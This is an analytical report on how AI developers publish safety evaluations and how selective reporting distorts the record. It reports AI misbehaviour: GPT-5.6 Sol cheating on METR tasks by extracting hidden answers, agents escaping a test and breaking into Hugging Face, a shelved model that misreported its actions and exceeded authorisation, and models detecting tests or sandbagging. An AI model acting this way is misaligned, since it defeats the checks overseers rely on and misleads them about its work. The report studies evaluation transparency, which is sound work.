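Developers might answer that the science is too young for fixed rules, and that experts have to weigh many kinds of evidence together. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* allows for this objection by asking for less than a binding rule. A developer could publish an example of results that would have led it to a higher risk rating, and remain free to change its mind as it learns more. A company that can reach a judgement seems able to write down one such example. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post said more bluntly that companies are silent on this because they report what benefits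 them.

OpenAI's August 2026 card partly answers the criticism. OpenAI argues that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon, so it bases the High classification on its four laboratory tests. For Critical, the next level up, it uses three tests of biological design and a majority rule. The models fell below the threshold on the first two, so OpenAI didn't run the third, which could not have changed the outcome. A reader can follow each step and object to any of them, for instance by doubting that predicting which proteins bind to each other is good evidence of an ability to design a new pathogen.

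The card is much less convincing on whether the models could speed up AI research. OpenAI ran none of its tests for this, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol performed much like the July version on "several intelligence evaluations", which the card doesn't name. The argument may well be right, but OpenAI uses it to claim that the model is below a danger threshold, and that claim needs better evidence than a decision to apply extra safeguards anyway.

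### Results with and without safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies must report both what a model can do without the safeguards added to reduce harm (pre-mitigation results) and what it does with them in place (post-mitigation results).

Suppose two models refuse every request for help with a chemical weapon. One has very little knowledge of chemistry, while the other could give expert help if its training didn't prevent it. Their post-mitigation results are identical, but a successful jailbreak or theft of the weights would be far more serious with the second model. Pre-mitigation results would reveal that difference, but they wouldn't show whether the safeguards work.

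Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
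|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 is similar to GPT-4o in knowledge but to Gemini 1.5 Pro in compliance. Together, the two columns suggest that o1's safeguards substantially reduced its risk and that GPT-4o's did not. The experiment is only a demonstration. Bowen and colleagues call their risk thresholds arbitrary, the models are old, and a model that complies with a request may still give useless advice.

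Bowen and colleagues also compared what developers had published about models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI had reported both pre- and post-mitigation results for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term and had published no post-mitigation results, while Google had published only post-mitigation results. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. Bowen and colleagues want companies to disclose at least whether a model exceeds danger thresholds set in advance, and preferably the raw scores. FAR.AI's position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* would require companies to disclose both kinds of result to approved government bodies.

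In practice there are more than two stages, because a chatbot has safety training built into the model and filters and monitors around it. OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests on the trained model with the filters and monitors switched off. When GPT-5.5 Instant's score for sexual content fell to 0.806, OpenAI said an additional safeguard is intended to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. It may do so, but the table doesn't include results with the safeguard on, so readers can't check its effect.

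Removing safeguards can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two biology and chemistry tests. A pre-mitigation score is therefore not always the worst case, and a developer that has both pre- and post-mitigation scores should report both.

### Reporting standards and how developers measure up

McCaslin and colleagues' standard, STREAM, turns most of these demands into a checklist. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, which cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how the test is built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting all of them. The information has to be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to search for the human baseline in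 someone else's paper. STREAM scores only the reporting, so a bad test can earn full marks if the developer describes it completely.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Its three authors had all helped write the standard, and they gave the companies a chance to object before the scores were final. If a criterion counts as met when any report met it for any test, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of them fully. On its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. The reports often omitted different things. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but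 no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. Much of the missing information would have been easy to supply, since a competitor had already published the equivalent.

No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include providing sample questions and elicitation details and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. Without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic's 33 private questions on biological weapons asked for simple facts or for complex planning.

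OpenAI's August 2026 card does better on some of these points. An informal comparison for its four tests of laboratory skill looks like this:

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI's card gives |
|---|---|
| Number and type of questions | Both, for all four tests |
| Sample question | None |
| Elicitation | Maximum reasoning effort, and a general sentence about prompts and scaffolding |
| Human baseline | Expert scores for all four tests, and the number of experts for three |
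| Thresholds | One for each test, without the date on which OpenAI set it |
| Results that would change the conclusion | A majority rule for the Critical level, but no stated rule for High |

The improvement is uneven. Elicitation can change a score by dozens of points, yet it is still one of the most vaguely described parts of a test. One company's card also isn't representative of the industry. The median test in the *Evaluation Cards* database had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.

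*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers matters that STREAM leaves out. It proposes that reports describe the circumstances of a test, including who ran it, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. An outside tester who finds nothing wrong after a month with the unprotected model has learned far more than one who finds nothing in two days with every filter switched on. The paper scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside testers, from 0 to 2 on each kind of information. The average was 0.86 overall and 1.25 for explaining what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. Reporting was inconsistent even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents scoring from 0.56 to 1.44.

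Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, worried instead that long reports go unread. Their short form, unrelated to *Evaluation Cards* despite the name, lists the languages and types of input tested, then each test with its measure, score and prompting method. They want it displayed wherever people choose or download a model. When they filled one in for OLMo 2, an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the only safety result they found was an average of 80.6 over six datasets. Five scores of 95 and one of 8.6 would produce the same average, and a user would want to know about the 8.6. However, the form doesn't cover tests whose results the developer leaves out.

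### Following a model's safety over time

The GPT-5.5 Instant card is more useful than most for following a trend, because OpenAI ran four successive models on the same tests. These are some of the scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Violent illicit behaviour | Gore | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.921 | 0.844 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.959 | 0.766 | 0.908 |
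| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.925 | 0.867 | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.934 | 0.703 | 0.810 |

The scores for violent illicit behaviour show no clear trend. Readers would have seen a small improvement if OpenAI had compared the new model only with GPT-5.3 Instant, but a small decline if it had used only GPT-5.2 Instant. Assuming the test set had 200 conversations, which is only a guess, a score around 0.93 has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the variation between models.

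The last column is more worrying because the score fell with every model, and the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19%. OpenAI tested only the last of these drops, found that it was not statistically significant, and counted the category among those where the new model was comparable to the old. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor can miss a long decline made up of small drops. It should also test the newest model against the oldest or the best in the table.

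Readers can't easily build such tables themselves because, as OpenAI warned in its August card, scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones. If OpenAI leaves earlier results out of the newest card, readers have little way to reconstruct the history.

A series can also end because the test becomes saturated. On OpenAI's test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.561 and the next three models each scored at least 0.990. By August, OpenAI had added stronger attacks. That was sensible, because a test that every model passes can still show a sharp decline but can't show improvement. However, a score of 0.992 would represent different levels of safety on the old and new tests.

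A new test has no earlier scores to compare with, so developers usually run older models on it too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for conversations with users showing signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran them on the October version of ChatGPT's default model and, retrospectively, on the August version. From August to October, the score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health.

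Those gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so a new model would avoid some of them even if it were no safer overall. The October update was designed to improve these conversations, so much of the gain may be real, but the table doesn't show how much. A developer could measure this by adding conversations chosen without looking at any model's answers.

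The addendum also includes a cleaner comparison, on a test that OpenAI hadn't built from its models' failures. On SimpleQA's four thousand factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52 and accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44. With that many questions, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about two points, so the rise in hallucinations is probably real, although rounding leaves some doubt. OpenAI reported the result without comment in a document about the model's improved support for people in distress. If it had published only the tests related to the update, outsiders would not have seen this possible side effect, which is a good reason to repeat a fixed set of tests with every release.

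When a developer changes how it scores a test, it can report the old measure beside the new one. OpenAI did this in May 2026 with HealthBench, which had been rewarding long answers. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant 47.9 before the new adjustment for length, and both scored 49.6 after it, so the apparent decline reflected shorter answers. Because OpenAI gave both scores and the average answer length, readers can check the effect of the change. OpenAI also explained that it had merged harassment with hate, and that "gore" was only a new name for its old "violence" test.

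Test results sometimes differ from what happens in real use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm, where a language model plays a difficult user over many turns. But in online experiments before the launch, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies. It released the model and promised to investigate the difference.

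The simulated users may be so much harder than real ones that the decline hardly matters. The live product may have safeguards that catch the bad replies. Or the online experiment may have been too small. If undesirable replies occurred in 0.05% of conversations and the new model doubled that rate, OpenAI would need roughly 47,000 conversations with each model to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The card gives neither the experiment's size nor the rates it found, so a reader can't choose between these explanations. OpenAI had made the same promise to investigate in May, in almost the same words, and the August card doesn't report what OpenAI learned.

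### When the model recognises a test

Behavior in tests may also differ from behavior in real use because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, its safety scores will be too good. It could also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities. Both errors make the model look safer than it is, and a larger sample won't remove them.

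Reporting standards still barely cover a model's awareness that it is being tested. None of STREAM's 28 criteria mentions it, but *Evaluation Cards* lists it, along with gaming and leaked questions, among the issues testers should deal with before running a test.

At a minimum, a report should state whether the developer looked for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, how it looked for them, and how often it found them in each test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning may mention a possible test. The developer can then report separate results for conversations with and without such a mention. Suppose a model mentions a possible test in 200 of 1,000 conversations, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 4% of the others. The overall failure rate is 3.4%, but 4% is the better guide to ordinary use.

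This split can mislead too, since the conversations that look like tests may also be easier, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A stronger check is to rewrite the same conversations to look more like real use, run them again and publish both scores. If the failure rate rises, the original score understated it. If it stays the same, the developer has some evidence that recognition made little difference, provided the rewritten versions were harder to recognise as tests. A developer that has done neither check can say so next to the score, so that readers know it may describe only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

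## How selection distorts a published record

The selection problem arises when the results a developer publishes differ systematically from the ones it keeps back. Readers can then get the wrong idea of the model even if every published result is accurate.

Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests on which a higher score means a safer model, and the scores are random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. If it publishes all ten, their expected average is 80. If it publishes only the best four, the expected scores are 95.4, 90.0, 86.6 and 83.8, which average 88.9. The expected average of the six it leaves out is 74.0.

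The distortion grows with the number of tests behind the four that readers see:

| Tests run | Expected average of the best four |
|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 82.9 |
| 10 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 93.3 |

A reader who sees four scores averaging 89 can't tell whether they come from a very safe model that took four tests or an ordinary one that took ten. The bias arises because higher scores are more likely to be published. If the developer names four of its ten tests beforehand and publishes those results whatever the scores, six results are still missing, but the expected average of the published scores is 80.

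How selection misleads the reader depends on where the ten scores come from. If the tests cover ten different harms, the gaps between scores mostly reflect real differences in how well the model handles each harm, and the six unpublished scores are for the harms it handles worst. If the scores come from ten runs of one test, the gaps are due to chance. The developer has then overstated the score, because the expected score on a new run is still 80, but it hasn't hidden any weakness.

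Selection can distort a published record without anyone intending it. A manager may pick the four best scores for a launch document, but the same four can also appear there because each team writes up the work it is pleased with. Readers are equally misled in both cases, but telling staff to be honest would help only in the first.

### Which tests a developer runs

Selection starts with the choice of which tests to run, before there are any scores. A developer that promises to publish every result can keep that promise without ever running a test that its model would fail.

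A developer may avoid a test on purpose, but often it will just run the tests that it knows how to build or that somebody in the company needs. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied how developers report on bias, privacy and other social effects of their models, and interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said that companies often run such tests only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets more attention because people have a better idea of how to measure it. This selection can flatter the developer even though it doesn't depend on any particular score, because the developer has probably worked hardest on the harms it measures.

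Developers also add tests after something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next flagship model, reports a new test informed by that incident. The test checks whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

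Developers should test for failures that have already happened, but OpenAI had more reason to fix this one than almost any other, so a perfect score on it is a poor guide to failures that haven't come up yet. The announcement also says that GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its production safeguards but doesn't say whether GPT-6 Astra did, so readers can't be sure that the comparison tested both models under the same conditions.

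### Which version and configuration it reports

A test's configuration can change a model's score substantially. ARC-AGI-3, which tests ability rather than safety, puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules it has to work out. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with software called the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the test's neutral standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the standard software lets the model keep notes of its own choosing, while the adapter also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

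OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening lines of its announcement. Both results are genuine. The higher score is a better estimate of what the model can do with good support, while the lower is better for comparing it with other companies' models. In a test of a dangerous ability, the developer would be tempted to choose the lower score.

Developers can also choose between many versions of a model. The most detailed evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. The leaderboard measures what people like, not safety, but the same kind of selection could affect any test.

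For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues sampled the site's contests at random between January and March 2025 and counted the unreleased models competing under false names. Meta had 27 in March alone, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten over the whole period. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The site published scores only for versions that the developer went on to release.

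Suppose a developer submits several equally good versions and publishes the highest score. Each measured score is the version's true level plus an error, because the number of votes is limited. On average, the highest score is above the expected score of any single version, because the developer publishes the score with the most favorable error. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected gain is 0.56 standard errors with two versions, 1.54 with ten and about 2.0 with 27.

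Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site. They entered one model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators rejected much of the criticism. They correctly pointed out that the gap between the two copies' scores was only noise, since the scores were within each other's margins of error, about 20 points either way. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher of two identical copies' scores, which would add about six points on average with margins of that size.

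The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation the simulation assumed. The arithmetic supports this objection, because if the scores follow a normal distribution, the 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the 50-point gain only about 27. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical versions and real data from the site, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

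*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that LMArena's reply refers to, distinguishes real differences in quality between versions from luck in the votes. Finding the best version is part of what a leaderboard is for. If customers then get that version, only the part of its higher score that comes from luck is a distortion, and that part shrinks as new visitors vote on the released model. For instance, if old and new votes count equally, an 11-point bonus from luck in the first 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after 3,000 more.

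LMArena probably has the better argument about the size of the bias on its site, but its answer on disclosure is weaker. Simon Willison, a technology blogger, objected that LMArena's first response left out the issue he found most interesting, that developers could leave the other versions' scores unpublished. Those scores would help outsiders judge how good a company is at building models. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three.

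LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. This rule would apply to a company that tested 27 versions but not to one that tested ten.

The study shows that developers had results they didn't publish, but it doesn't show that Meta released the version with the highest score, because Singh and colleagues never saw the private versions' final scores. Many of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

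A score in a system card is more exposed to this problem than a leaderboard score, which new votes can correct. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe versions of a model on 200 prompts each, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. On average, the lowest measured failure rate among the ten will be about 2.8%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the published failure rate will be only slightly more than half the true rate. The developer may well have acted in good faith, since choosing the version with the fewest failures is sensible. It can remove the bias by testing the chosen version again on new prompts and publishing the second score.

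### How it counts a result

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and got three very different estimates of its ability from the same data. METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

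| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the cheated tasks are dropped (50 of 80), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon changes much more because METR uses the results to estimate how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and a few long tasks can change that estimate greatly. Leaving out the cheated attempts removed all the data on several of these long tasks.

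None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions. Under METR's standard rule, any cheating METR fails to detect still counts as success.

The choice of figure affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A company advertising its model's skill would prefer the figure of over 270 hours, while one trying to show that its model was below a danger threshold would prefer 11.3.

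METR published all three results and said none was a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence, including scores OpenAI shared with it, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is good practice when a score depends so heavily on a disputed rule. It also helps that METR did not choose its standard treatment of cheating in response to this model's results.

Rules for leaving out data can cause selection even when no one is aiming for a particular score. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a fallback model was used on them.

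The exclusion is reasonable, because another model had helped with those nine tasks. But leaving them out raised Fable's score if they were harder than average, and lowered it if they were easier. They make up 7.4% of the test, so counting them all as passes rather than failures would raise Fable's score by 7.4 points, which is more than Astra's lead. OpenAI also compared Astra below its maximum effort setting with Fable at maximum effort, which if anything should have favoured Fable.

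### Which results it publishes

A missing result could mean that the developer never ran the test, ran it and got a bad score, or preferred a different test. Studies that count missing reports can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, looked at which well-known tests the developers of seven leading models had reported. For nine tests of general ability, the developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results. Most models had scores on at least three of these tests, and three models had scores on eight. For nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour, the developers had reported only five of 63 possible results, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the tests.

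Stanford HAI notes that developers do run internal safety tests but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, for instance, wouldn't fill any of the 63 places because the prompt set is OpenAI's own. The tables show that developers share far fewer safety tests than ability tests, but not that they had stopped testing for safety or that anyone hid a bad score.

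Reuel and colleagues collected a much larger sample of 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They scored each report on seven subjects, from bias and sensitive content to environmental impact and the working conditions of content moderators. A report scored 0 if it didn't mention a test, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. Only 8% of the developers' release reports covered the working conditions of moderators and data workers.

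The gap between developers' and outsiders' scores probably overstates how much more careful the outsiders were. Reuel and colleagues found many of the outside papers by searching for the seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so their sample favored papers that contained results. A paper about bias will naturally describe a test of bias, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out.

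Changes over time are better evidence of developers' motives. Reporting on environmental impact fell from an average of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. These averages cover only four and eleven models, and the mix of companies changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its latest release. It knew how to run such tests, so a lack of methods is not a good explanation for the change.

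The interviews strongly hint that companies omit some results deliberately. A person from a commercial developer said that companies leave out environmental results because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. This evidence comes from a small number of anonymous people, and the first was speaking about companies in general. Both remarks concern whole subjects that companies find awkward, and neither person described running a particular test, seeing a bad score and withholding it.

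Researchers need the unpublished results as well as the published ones to demonstrate that kind of selection. Turner and colleagues had both for *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must give their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not a journal publishes them. The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the medical literature for each trial.

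| The FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The published articles also made the drugs' average effect look about a third larger than the FDA found. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, so selection exaggerated a real benefit.

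The 11 trials that looked positive in print, but that the FDA did not judge positive, show that selection can continue after the decision to publish. The articles appeared to depart from the analysis the companies had planned. A developer might similarly change its scoring rule after seeing its model's answers.

Even this study couldn't establish whether companies didn't submit their disappointing trials or journals rejected them. It does prove that publication depended on the result, which the two AI studies could not do. That isn't proof that AI developers behave the same way, although they have a similar motive and usually face less pressure from journals, since they publish their own system cards.

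Staff can also introduce selection when they check their results. People tend to look for mistakes in a score that disappoints them and accept one that pleases them. Suppose ten tests each contain a serious error, five in the model's favour and five against it. If staff investigate only the low scores, they'll correct some or all of the errors that hurt the model and leave the other five. Each correction is right, but together they leave the published results biased in the model's favour. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score for hate to grading errors, and a grader that made as many errors in the model's favour might never have attracted attention. A developer can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of answers from every test.

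Developers can also filter the results of outside tests. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone after their review. But OpenAI would have had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

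### When the results appear

A developer that eventually publishes every result can still mislead people who decide early whether to use a model. This can happen when the model card is late, or when some results are published before others. An automated test takes hours, while a study with human experts may take months, so the first document will tend to contain the faster tests. If a model does better on those, its launch record will look too good even though the developer hasn't deliberately withheld anything.

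Repeated testing creates another problem, because the developer chooses when to stop. Suppose a model is slightly too unsafe to meet the company's standard but has a 30% chance of passing the test by luck. After each failure, staff make a small change that has no real effect and test again, until the model passes. The chance of at least one pass in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The published score would be true, and each new attempt may have seemed reasonable. But if the model passed on the fifth attempt, a reader who knew about the four failures would give the score much less weight.

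Scores also get the most attention when they are first published. LMArena used to announce a model it had tested before release once the model had received 2,000 votes in total, including votes from the private test. A lucky score would therefore be near its most inflated when the press was writing about it. Similarly, if a developer corrects a score in a system card several weeks after launch, fewer people will read the change log than read the original.

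### Which models reach the public

Developers usually publish system cards for models they release. If a developer cancels a model because of poor test results, it may never publish those results, and the published record then consists mainly of models that passed.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised, without checking with them.

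Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model could turn to outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe. But it had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was hard to find the right balance between persistence and staying within limits.

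Neither report gives a score, a failure rate or the number of tests. OpenAI can presumably measure these things, because the system card it published for GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and deceives users. A reader could look up how often the released model failed, but the press reports only described the shelved one as worse.

OpenAI released the next Astra, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The card's highlights, quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that the new models performed similarly on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The quoted highlights don't mention GPT-6.1 Astra, though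 the card's detailed results might.

Safety tests are meant to keep models that fail them from being released, and OpenAI deserves credit for saying publicly why it shelved one. Customers lose little if they never see the scores of a model they can't use. The missing scores matter more to someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's training methods are getting safer. Most alignment scores seem to have held steady from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, but a comparison of released models alone would leave out the model between them that was bad enough to cancel.

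## What to infer from results that are missing

Assuming the worst about a missing score is right only under strict conditions, and AI safety results meet few of them. Economists have studied these conditions mostly for restaurants, food and other products whose sellers know more about quality than their customers do. They found that if buyers always treat silence as bad news, nearly every seller gains by disclosing and only the worst stay silent, a process called unravelling.

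### Why silence could mean the worst

The argument comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose a model's safety is a whole number from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest and each number is equally likely. The developer knows the number and wants buyers to think it is high. The developer can either publish the true number at no cost or say nothing.

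Buyers might begin by taking silence to mean an average model, a 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 then gain by publishing. Once they have published, the silent models are the 1s, 2s and 3s, so buyers who notice this revise their estimate, and the process repeats:

| Buyers take silence to mean | Who gains by publishing | Who is left silent | True average of the silent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
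| 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At the end, buyers know how safe every model is, including those with no published results. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this research, points out that a law requiring disclosure would then be a needless expense.

Real industries don't behave as if this were true. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, point out that trade associations for restaurants, hospitals and used-car dealers have all fought disclosure rules. They would have had little reason to if all but their worst members were going to disclose anyway.

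The process can stop early if only some buyers are naive. Suppose half of them always take silence to mean 3, and the other half work out the true average. If developers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the naive buyers assume 3 and the careful ones estimate 1.5, which averages 2.25. A developer with a 2 therefore does better by saying nothing.

### When the developer may have no result

Unravelling can fail even when every buyer reasons perfectly. The argument for it assumes that every developer has a result, an assumption Dye dropped in 1985. Without it, sellers with fairly bad news can hide among sellers with no news, as *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) summarises the idea.

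Take 100 developers, and suppose that 50 never ran the test, for reasons that have nothing to do with how safe their models are. Buyers can't tell which 50. The untested models average 3. Among the tested ones, ten have each number from 1 to 5. If the 1s and 2s stay silent, 70 developers are silent, and the average of their models is:

(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 70 ≈ 2.57

A developer that scored 3 gains by publishing, because buyers assume that silent developers average 2.57. A developer that scored 2 has no reason to publish, so disclosure stops there. Buyers' estimate for the silent developers is correct on average, but 20 bad results stay hidden.

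That average combines the 50 untested models, which average 3, with the 20 whose results are hidden, which average 1.5. If a buyer learns that a particular silent developer did run the test, the buyer's estimate for that developer's model should drop from 2.57 to 1.5. Evidence that a test took place is therefore valuable to a reader even without the score.

Bad results are harder to hide when nearly everyone runs the test. If only ten of the 100 developers had no result, readers would infer an average score of about 1.7 for developers that published nothing, even if only those with a 1 were hiding their results. Developers with a 2 would therefore publish. In this example, they start to publish once fewer than one developer in six lacks a result.

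### Why a developer with a good result might say nothing

Publishing may have a cost, and Dranove and Jin report that in models with such a cost, only sellers above a certain quality disclose. In the earlier case where every developer has a result, if publishing costs the equivalent of 1.2 points, publishing a 5 is worth 3.8, which is more than the 3 for staying silent. Publishing a 4 is worth 2.8, so it is worthwhile only after the 5s have published and the value of silence has fallen to 2.5. Once the 4s have published too, silence is worth 2 and publishing a 3 is worth only 1.8, so developers with a 3 never publish.

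When a developer already has a score, the most likely drawbacks of publishing it are legal exposure and the precedent it sets. Dranove and Jin cite work by Grubb on sellers who withhold a good result because they fear having to disclose a worse one later. If a developer publishes an excellent jailbreak score for one model, readers can more easily notice if the next model's score is missing.

Every company in an industry may also prefer to stay silent, including the one with the best result. Cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have put people off smoking altogether. Similarly, if a model resists 60% of serious attacks and its rivals resist 40%, publishing the better result would still alarm customers who had assumed it was close to 100%.

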